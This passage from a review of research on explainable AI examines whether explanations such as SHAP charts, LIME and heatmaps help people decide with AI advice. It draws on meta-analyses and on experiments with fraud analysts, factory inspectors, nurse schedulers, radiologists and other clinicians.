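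A trial can use fewer people if everyone works both with and without explanations. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, it needs about 970 people in total instead of nearly 4,000. Having each person judge more cases also reduces the number needed, because luck then accounts for less of the spread in scores. But 970 radiologists or air traffic controllers would still be hard to recruit.

### Earlier and broader syntheses

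Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found only nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They estimated an effect of 0.59 compared with no support and 0.07 compared with AI-only support, but the second was not significant (−0.15 to 0.30). These estimates are very close to Haag's, but the two analyses share articles, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Schemmer and colleagues also counted some confidence scores as explanations, whereas Haag treated a recommendation with a confidence score as AI-only support.

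The 2022 analysis also gives a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall. For the comparison with AI-only support, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74. With a spread of 11 points, this means anything from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 8. A company that adds explanations to its own software could therefore see a result far from the average. The results of Haag's studies vary less, and most of the variation comes from five unusual results. Removing those five hardly changes the average, which is then 0.10.

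Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. People did better with AI than alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39), so on average there was no complementarity. Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention.

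The evidence for that advice is weaker than Haag's second comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two sets of experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Those differences could easily obscure a small benefit.

The same problem affects a newer result that seems to point the other way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. By late October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers. As in earlier work, people did better with AI than alone, by 0.53, but among the 171 effects that allowed the comparison, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed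 larger gains over unaided people. However, the comparison was again with people who had no support, so the AI systems that gave explanations may simply have been better or easier to use. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and say it does not establish a cause.

### Whether people could learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 synthesis was too pessimistic about people because the experiments gave them little chance to learn. They recorded the design of each experiment in all 74 of its papers. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practicing or finding out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback after each case.

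When people had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In experiments without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered.

A fraud analyst who learns the outcome of each case might notice, for example, that scores driven mainly by the buyer's browser are usually false alarms. The explanation would then help the analyst judge how often the system is wrong on similar cases. Without the outcomes, the analyst could not discover this pattern.

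The evidence for it is limited, though. No experiment in the set assigned feedback at random, and the few that offered it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only three of the ten reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case, so the reanalysis cannot show learning directly.

Feedback at work is also less complete than in a laboratory. An analyst who accepts a fraudulent payment eventually learns of the mistake through the cardholder's complaint, but a customer whose genuine payment is rejected may just shop elsewhere. The analyst would then learn much more about missed frauds than about false alarms, and could draw the wrong conclusions about which explanations to believe.

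### Why the results vary

The effect depends partly on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when making decisions (−0.27), but not when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). Nearly all research on explanations concerns decisions. Within that research, Schemmer and colleagues found that people gained more from AI on texts than on tables of data, perhaps because anyone can read a highlighted sentence and judge it. Haag argues that an explanation has to suit the mental work a task requires, so the same type can help with one task and hinder another. Haag cites an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which feature attributions changed how much weight people gave to facts about a borrower and sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions.

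The relative skill of the person and the AI seems to matter more than the display. In the 2024 synthesis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73 percent) the same across different tasks. People identified 81 percent of birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

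Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That would make explanations more useful to experts, who can recognise a bad reason. But part of the pattern arises because a more accurate AI leaves a person fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake.

The quality of the explanation also matters, but researchers seldom measure it. Haag wanted to test whether the AI's accuracy or the explanation's validity affected the results, but too few studies reported these measures or the values varied too little.

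*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) examined a case that most experiments ignore, in which the AI's advice is right but its explanation is wrong. In an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations made the person and the AI less successful together, even though the advice was correct. The incorrect explanations also taught people faulty reasoning, which left them with a poorer grasp of how to do the task once the AI was gone. Counting right and wrong recommendations would not reveal this second harm. It could arise at work even with a faithful explanation. If a chart repeatedly shows a suppressor as important, a trainee may come to believe that an irrelevant feature is evidence of fraud.

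Explanations can also have opposing effects on how people feel about the AI. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw a SHAP chart, and nobody received feedback. The model was originally 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that only half of its recommendations were right.

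Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result. Participants with either attitude switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. When the researchers controlled for these attitudes, however, participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. They conclude that explanations encourage both scrutiny and complacency, and that the effect of complacency is larger.

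Participants' behaviour supports this only modestly. On average, they switched from right to wrong 1.0 times in twelve and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so the advice made them slightly less accurate. The published correlations imply that people with a SHAP chart made about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones, but both differences could be due to chance. The researchers also measured attitudes after the task and did not vary them at random. Someone who had followed the AI several times may have said afterwards that it was competent in order to make sense of their choices.

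### From online workers to professionals

Most of these participants were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks for small stakes. Such experiments are good at revealing general tendencies, such as people agreeing more readily with advice that comes with reasons. Researchers can also recruit the hundreds or thousands of people needed to measure a small effect, more than any hospital ward or fraud team can supply. If an explanation doesn't help people check something as simple as a price, a developer has good reason to doubt it before testing it on staff.

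These experiments are much less informative about how a knowledgeable reader would use the same explanation. The experiment on student dropouts by Spillner and colleagues gives a hint. Among people who had never used AI, written explanations were about equally convincing whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched to its answer in 76.7 percent of cases where it was right and 73.3 percent of cases where it was wrong. For people with some experience of AI, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent. They were more discerning, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. Experience with AI is also not the same as expertise in the task, which might help more.

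The syntheses differ on whether the kind of participant matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in 2024, but in their 2026 analysis online workers gained less from AI than other people did. Neither result concerns the added value of an explanation.

Higher stakes could make professionals check recommendations more or less carefully. A doctor has far more reason to check than someone who earns a few cents for a correct answer, but also has less time and may find it easier to defend a mistake that the software recommended. Errors are also usually rarer at work than in experiments. Matschak and colleagues' participants received a wrong recommendation in every second case. A professional whose system is wrong once in fifty cases may stop looking for errors, however good the explanations are.

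Finally, these averages mostly give all mistakes equal weight, though employers care about some more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can be worth involving a person who prevents a few very costly errors, even if overall accuracy falls. By the retailer's figures, missing a fraud costs nearly four times as much as blocking a genuine payment of the same value. An explanation that helped analysts catch one more fraud but led them to block two more genuine payments would lower their accuracy but still save money.

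## Tests with fraud analysts, factory inspectors and shift planners

The online retailer's three fraud analysts took part in two experiments that used the same random forest and the same three explanation methods. For the second, the researchers changed the mix of payments, the choices open to the analysts and the measure of success. These changes altered which display looked best.

### When half the payments are fraudulent

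In the first experiment, Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments with intermediate scores, making sure that half were fraudulent. The analysts could only accept or reject each payment. They judged 200 payments without output from the model, then 200 with the score, then 900 with the score and an explanation. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method designed for models built from decision trees) each supplied 300 of the explanations.

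| Display | Correct decisions (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Genuine payments rejected (%) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0 | 35.9 | 15.7 | 59.5 |
| With score | 51.0 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 44.6 |
| With score and LIME | 58.6 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 50.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 25.6 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate without the score or explanations. The score made them a quarter faster but reduced their accuracy to about chance, and adding explanations recovered part of the loss. Jesus and colleagues report that this recovery was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. Jesus and colleagues had planned the sample to detect differences of 15 points, and the gains over the score alone were between 5.5 and 8.7 points.

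The coin-toss result is less alarming than it looks because it depends on the share of fraud in the sample. With the score on the screen, the analysts accepted about 78 percent of the payments, which is sensible when 15 percent are fraudulent but not when half are. If they had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15 percent fraud, they would have been right 77 percent of the time with the data alone, 72 percent with the score, and 78 to 81 percent with an explanation. Data alone would have dropped from first place to fourth. The analysts might have behaved differently with a different mix, but changing the share of fraud can clearly change which condition comes first.

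The analysts answered three questions about each explanation on a five-point scale. Many answers were neutral and almost none were at the extremes. TreeInterpreter got the most favourable answers, although the analysts were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two methods. They rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the analysts disliked LIME's repetitiveness. It used only 34 of the 111 features, compared with TreeInterpreter's 107, and one feature appeared in about 90 percent of LIME's explanations. For the same payment, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average fewer than two of their six lines.

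### Counting mistakes in dollars

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that the share of correct decisions is the wrong measure for this job. It treats a 20-dollar order like a 2,000-dollar one, and a missed fraud like a blocked customer. They replaced it with *percent dollar regret*, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned:

percent dollar regret = 100 × [ (β + δλ) × B + α × M ] ÷ [ (1 + λ) × G ]

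B is the total value of the genuine payments that the analyst blocks, M is the total value of the frauds that the analyst accepts, and G is the total value of all genuine payments. The other letters are the cost assumptions behind the 21 percent cut-off for rejecting a payment. When the analyst blocks a genuine customer, β = 0.5 is the chance of losing the sale and δ = 0.1 is the chance of losing that customer for good. The customer's future business is worth λ = 3 times the payment, and a missed fraud costs α = 3 times the payment.

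With these values the formula becomes

percent dollar regret = 100 × (0.8 × B + 3 × M) ÷ (4 × G)

Suppose two analysts review the same 20 payments. Seventeen are genuine and worth 100 dollars each, so perfect decisions would earn 4 × 1,700 = 6,800 dollars. The other three are fraudulent and worth 50, 100 and 600 dollars. Analyst A catches every fraud but blocks two genuine customers, which costs 0.8 × 200 = 160 dollars, a regret of 2.4 percent. Analyst B blocks one genuine customer and accepts the 600-dollar fraud, which costs 0.8 × 100 + 3 × 600 = 1,880 dollars, a regret of 27.6 percent. Both analysts are right 18 times out of 20. If Analyst B had missed the 50-dollar fraud instead, the regret would have been 3.4 percent.

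### The same analysts with a realistic mix

In the second experiment, about 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real queue. The analysts could escalate a payment as well as accept or reject it, and Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as a correct decision with a ten-minute penalty. They used 500 new payments for each display and added two kinds of dummy explanation. One listed six features picked at random, and the other listed useless details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address. If analysts did better with real explanations than with these, it would show that the content mattered and not just the presence of six coloured lines.

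| Display | Percent dollar regret | Correct (%) | Frauds caught (%) | Genuine payments rejected (%) | Escalated (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 | 5.9 | 79.2 |
| With score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 51.3 |
| With score and SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 67.3 |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 | 2.8 | 65.6 |
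| With score and LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 57.7 |
| With score and random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 56.3 |
| With score and irrelevant details | 9.7 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 62.2 |

The researchers found no evidence that any of the three methods reduced the retailer's losses. Losses were about the same whether analysts saw random features or only the score, and about the same whether they saw irrelevant details or SHAP. The score did not measurably reduce losses either.

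The choice of measure matters. With LIME, the analysts made the highest share of correct decisions but also lost the most money, because they blocked fewer genuine customers and missed more fraud. An analyst who accepted everything would be right about 85 percent of the time, more often than these analysts were with any display.

The score did save analysts time, cutting the average from 79 seconds per payment to 51. If these averages include the ten-minute penalty for escalation, as the researchers' description implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from sending fewer payments to senior staff. Explanations added back between 6 and 16 seconds. The dummy explanations also added time, so at least part of the delay may come from having more to read.

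The researchers had expected explanations to make analysts more confident and so less likely to escalate. The analysts escalated about 11 payments in 500 with the score alone, 13 to 16 with the real explanations, and 6 to 8 with the dummy ones. These numbers are too small to support any conclusion about confidence.

The same is true of much of the table. Each display had only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49.3 percent of them with the score alone and 38.4 percent with SHAP, a difference of eight payments that could be due to chance. Dollar regret fluctuates even more, because a few large payments can dominate it. If every payment had been worth the same, the analysts' error rates would have produced regret of roughly 9.7 percent with LIME and 11.2 percent with the irrelevant details. The actual figures were 11.6 and 9.7 percent, so which display had the lower regret depended on which payments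 happened to be large.

The results also call for caution because only three analysts took part, so the researchers could randomise payments but not people. All three saw the displays in stages, first the data, then the score, then the explanations, so the effects of practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the display. They had also already seen such explanations in the first experiment. They work for one merchant, with one model, and the payments date from autumn 2019. Getting more analysts would have been hard because, according to a summary on AIhub, a website about AI research, these three had to interrupt their normal work to take part.

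The score seemed to harm accuracy in the first experiment but not in the second. Neither experiment found a significant benefit from explanations over the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions dramatically different from those of the first experiment, but this is truer of the score than of explanations. Together, the two experiments make a large benefit from explanations unlikely in this job, but they could easily have missed a small one.

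### Circuit boards at Siemens

A test with factory inspectors had a very different result. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heatmaps at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs, about ten seconds each. Of these boards, 28 were defective. An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could be wrong, but not how often.

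The researchers randomly assigned the workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, which marked where the board differed from a faultless one, for example where a component was missing. They excluded six of the 56 workers for running out of time and two for approving every board. The remaining 48 had an average of almost 14 years' experience.

Because most boards were good, the researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. It was 88.6 percent with the score alone and 96.3 percent with heatmaps, a gain of 7.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers caught 82 percent of the defects without heatmaps and 93 percent with them. They took about five seconds per board either way.

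Workers with heatmaps followed right advice more often (98.6 percent of the time, compared with 93.5 percent without them) and overrode wrong advice more often (96.9 percent, compared with 86.4). If the heatmaps had only persuaded workers to trust the system, workers would have overridden wrong advice less often. The system's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so workers with heatmaps caught on average about half an error more each. Most of the benefit came from the other 195 boards, where workers without heatmaps wrongly overrode the system about 13 times and workers with heatmaps about three times.

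The heatmaps helped mainly by reducing underreliance, and there may be simpler ways to do that. Nobody had told the workers that the system was right on 195 boards out of 200. If they had known, the group without heatmaps might have overridden it less, though they might also have stopped looking for its mistakes. The experiment also had no group that saw a meaningless heatmap.

Nearly three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the system alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent. That suggests that workers and AI together do better than either alone, but the researchers did not test workers without any AI. When they repeated the task with online workers who had no factory experience, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the professionals, so recognising a defect in the marked area evidently took little expertise.

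### Chest X-rays

In a second experiment, Senoner and colleagues asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. The design was similar, but the radiologists worked online and had more time per image. Balanced accuracy was 79.1 percent with the score alone and 83.8 percent with heatmaps, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3).

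The radiologists found 90.4 percent of the lesions both with and without heatmaps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Heatmaps reduced the number of healthy patients wrongly reported as having a lesion from about 14 to about ten out of 43, based on the published averages. That would spare some people an unnecessary scan.

The heatmaps did not make the radiologists better at catching the AI's mistakes. With heatmaps, they followed right advice more often (82.1 percent of the time, up from 72.4) but overrode less of the wrong advice (50.8 percent, down from 57.7). The AI was again wrong on five of the 50 X-rays, so it was 90 percent accurate. The radiologists' accuracy rose by about 8 points, from about 71 percent without heatmaps to 79 percent with them. They would have gained 7.8 of those points by agreeing with all advice 9.7 points more often, whether it was right or wrong.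 The used-car experiment showed a similar pattern.

Senoner and colleagues write that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues quote this, directly after citing the radiologists' results, as evidence that explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The claim holds for the factory workers but not for the radiologists, who overruled wrong outputs less often with heatmaps. There were only five wrong outputs, so the decline may be due to chance, but the results don't show an improvement.

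The radiologists found more than six of the seven lesions on average, while the AI alone found only five, but the radiologists also raised many false alarms. A hospital worried about missing cancers might prefer the radiologists even though the AI was more accurate.

### What a heatmap adds to a photograph

A heatmap on a circuit board shows the inspector where to look. The inspector can see whether a component is missing there, and if the board looks normal, the alarm is probably false. The inspectors could therefore check the system's answer in seconds, much as participants could with the highlighted routes in the maze experiments. The six lines on the fraud analyst's screen don't allow this kind of check, because many honest customers also place large orders from unusual browsers.

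The heatmap also gives a location, which the score does not. The defect is already in the photograph, but a worker with ten seconds per board might well overlook it. The fraud analysts' explanations mostly repeated details already on the screen, and the analysts had perhaps a minute to read them.

X-rays seem to fall in between. A radiologist can look at the marked area, but a faint shadow may be a lesion or a harmless overlap of ribs and vessels, and looking may not show which. Heatmaps are also more useful for checking an alarm than an all-clear. When the system misses a lesion, there may be no mark on it, and an unmarked image can make the radiologist less inclined to search. That would fit the finding that radiologists overrode wrong advice less often, although the researchers did not report separate results for missed lesions and false alarms.

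The two groups also saw different kinds of cases. The inspectors saw every board, including the easy ones, so following the system was nearly always the right choice. The fraud analysts saw mostly the payments that the software was least sure about. An explanation that increases trust in the system is therefore much more useful to the inspectors than to the analysts, and it is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to the heatmaps and how much to the quality of the advice.

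### Planners who read explanations and changed nothing

Shift plans are even less like circuit boards, because nobody can tell at a glance whether one is good. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype with 16 staff at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or deputies who drew up shift plans, and four were nurses. The software forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. It then suggests changes to the shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift has too many staff.

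Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order. The software chooses its suggestions by adding up penalties for staffing gaps and broken rules. Each explanation was a short phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing", that named the penalty the change would reduce most. The explanations are unusually faithful because they come directly from the calculation.

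Participants accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence in their decisions was also almost the same, at 5.69 and 5.75 out of 7. Yet most of those who discussed the explanations liked them. Eleven called them meaningful or useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Three participants complained of too much text, and three had not noticed the explanations.

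The participants wore eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, they spent 24 percent of their viewing time on the list of suggestions, up from 19 percent, and 65 percent on the shift plan, down from 73 percent. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people read the explanation instead of checking the plan, and that it mainly reassured them. This is plausible, and worrying because planners would notice a bad suggestion by looking at the plan. But people may also have looked at the plan less because they knew from the explanation which part mattered.

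The experiment cannot settle this because it had no correct answers. The researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted, not whether they accepted the good ones. Someone could accept four suggestions both with and without explanations, but choose better ones with them. Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a modest effect. The ward, its 22 nurses and some of the data were invented. People who felt more confident accepted fewer suggestions, with or without explanations, and this finding was robust.

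In one version of the study's forecasts, a shaded band around the line showed the range in which the true value would probably fall, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast. This information helps people judge how far to trust a forecast, but many participants misread it. When asked which days had the most uncertain forecast, they often chose the days where the band was highest instead of widest. They identified 94 percent of the days on which they needed to change the plan, but only 41 percent of the days with the least uncertain forecast of care needs. A note on how to read the band did not solve the problem.

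The band also lowered the planners' confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but here it came largely with confusion. "What do I do with the uncertainty?" one planner asked. Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain.

Human-resources managers can also like explanations without benefiting from them. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested how such managers responded to explanations from a system that recommends job candidates. The explanations could improve managers' opinion of the system, depending on how much they knew about AI. Only one type, a list of additional important features, improved their measured understanding overall. Counterfactual explanations and plain-language accounts of the system's criteria had no effect on understanding or made it worse. Managers who rated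 their knowledge of AI highly were more likely to feel helped but understood less, possibly because they were overconfident. The test did not measure hiring decisions.

### Explanations in daily work

Experiments inside working organisations are rarer, and they seldom separate the effect of the explanation from that of the rest of the system. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a hospital in Taiwan introduced in July 2023 for 156 nurses in eight departments. Compared with the previous six months of manual planning, the time needed to make a monthly schedule fell from 32 hours to 6, the error rate fell from 18.3 to 4.8 percent, and the nurses' satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

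The system included SHAP explanations, and the 82 nurses who regularly looked at them tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). Shia and colleagues take this as evidence that explainability works as an intervention, but satisfied nurses may also have been more curious about the system. Every department received the whole system, including an optimiser that draws up the schedule and enforces the rules on rest and staffing, and the optimiser alone could account for the savings. SHAP explained a forecast of each nurse's capacity for work, not the optimiser's choice between nurses.

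According to the published figures, novice nurses worked exactly 69 each of night, weekend, overtime and consecutive night shifts before the change, and exactly 49 of each afterwards. Identical counts for four different kinds of shift are hard to believe, so the results need confirmation elsewhere.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a multinational fashion company with employees who decide how many products to send to each store. The employees received recommendations from two models that performed about equally well, only one of which they could interpret. When they felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the model they could not interpret, and they performed better with it.

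The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 people at the company to find out why. They concluded that employees who could follow a model's reasoning sometimes overestimated how well they understood it, and rejected good recommendations because they thought they had found a flaw. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees could not see the other model's reasoning, so they could not find fault with it. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test that model, which seems to have reassured them.

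By contrast, the car buyers and the radiologists agreed with the AI more often when they saw an explanation. The fashion employees knew their products and stores well and had their own ideas about what should drive demand, so seeing the model's rule gave them specific points to dispute. The two models were different and may have made different recommendations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. It still shows that giving reasons can increase underreliance among experienced staff, even when the advice is good.

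## Tests with doctors

Many medical trials compare doctors who see an explained AI recommendation with doctors who have no AI. Trials that also include doctors who see the recommendation without an explanation mostly find that explanations add a small gain or none, though a few find a larger gain or a loss.

### Skin lesions and brain tumours

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged whether 16 close-up images of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They first saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. In a second phase, they judged the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation that named the features supporting it and marked where they were. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, a statistically significant gain.

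Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8 percent of the time. Each image accounts for about six points of accuracy, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per doctor. All the doctors saw the version without explanations first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same images twice.

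These explanations are unusual, though, because Chanda and colleagues trained the system on images in which dermatologists had marked the features they use to tell melanomas from moles. A doctor can therefore check the marked spot for the named feature, much as the factory inspectors could look for a missing component. Eye-tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI or when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

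Neurosurgeons graded brain tumours significantly more accurately with an AI's prediction, but adding a heatmap brought no significant further gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

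When neurosurgeons changed a decision because of the heatmap, 31 percent of the changes were for the worse. If every neurosurgeon read every scan, there were 875 readings, and the 0.8-point gain amounts to a net seven more correct readings. If each change either fixed an error or introduced one, the heatmap altered only about 18 readings, roughly 12 for the better and six for the worse. The neurosurgeons nearly always kept the decision they had made from the scan and the prediction.

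### Insulin doses and sepsis treatment

Most medical trials concern diagnosis. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a treatment decision, the next insulin dose for a hospital patient with type 2 diabetes. The system recommends a dose and can list the ten factors, or pairs of factors, that most influenced the recommendation. It identifies them with an extension of Shapley values that also measures the joint effect of two inputs, such as a recent dose and the blood sugar that followed it.

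Eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior, chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, then with both the dose and the explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Their average error, measured against doses agreed on by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units when they worked alone to 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 when the explanation was added. The share of doses that roughly matched the specialists' rose from 81.9 percent with the AI's dose to 84.8 percent with the explanation as well. The overall drop in average error was statistically significant, but the drop at each step was not, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation helped.

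Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the juniors, and the senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. But confidence rose in both groups, from an average of 7.2 out of 10 when they worked alone to 7.8 with the AI's dose and 8.5 with the explanation.

He and colleagues then gave the clinicians faulty explanations for ten cases. They shuffled the factors and their supposed effects, and experts checked that none of the resulting reasons could apply even to a rare patient. The recommended doses still came from the same model, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed, with junior doctors the most affected. This fits the finding by Spitzer and colleagues that a wrong explanation can reduce the benefit of correct advice. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who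 noticed an absurd reason and sensibly became less sure of the dose would have scored lower.

A panel of doctors reviewed early versions of the genuine explanations, and the engineers turned their objections into rules. For instance, the explanation should not present a rise in blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin, and it should not put much weight on missing records. The overlap between the system's ten main factors and the ones that experts considered most important rose from 58.6 to 80.6 percent. But the rules changed only the explanation, not the dosing model, and such changes can make an explanation more convincing to doctors but less faithful to the model. If the model does react to missing records, for example, a clinician is now less likely to find out.

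*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) encourages a similar approach. Clinicians use the checklist to rate how relevant and actionable an explanation is and how well it fits expert beliefs. The checklist also includes technical checks of correctness and consistency. None of its 14 items involves comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation.

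Treatment advice is also harder to score than a diagnosis because a doctor can follow part of it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues gave 24 intensive-care clinicians AI recommendations for real cases of sepsis. Doctors often disagree about how to treat sepsis, and patients may die even with the best care. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often chose to follow some parts of a recommendation and reject or postpone others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. A doctor might, for example, give the suggested fluids but wait an hour before starting a drug to raise blood pressure. Recording that decision as either an acceptance or a rejection of the recommendation would misrepresent it.

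### A deliberately biased model

Supporters have long hoped that explanations would alert doctors to a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heatmap.

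The researchers had built a bias into some of the models. One gave pneumonia a high probability whenever the patient was 80 or older. These models lowered the participants' accuracy by 11.3 points without a heatmap and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray with no bearing on the diagnosis, but that did not lead enough clinicians to reject the advice. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, graduate students did notice the snow, but they had been asked to judge the classifier, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. In comments that MDedge published, Jabbour later said that researchers should validate models carefully to identify biased behaviour before hospitals use them.

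Other experiments had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of mammograms by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the result does not depend on the flaws of any particular algorithm. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

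*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in one trial with 153 primary care physicians. Each physician diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, naming up to three possibilities per patient. All of them saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. The researchers randomly assigned some to see only these, and others to also see a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text written by a language model.

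The physicians' first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time without AI and about 33 percent of the time with it. The group with no explanation gained the most. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the language model's text helped the physicians least. DHInsights adds that results with the text did not differ significantly from results with the prediction alone, and that physicians who read the text were better at knowing when they were right. Results for such texts also depend on their format, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*.

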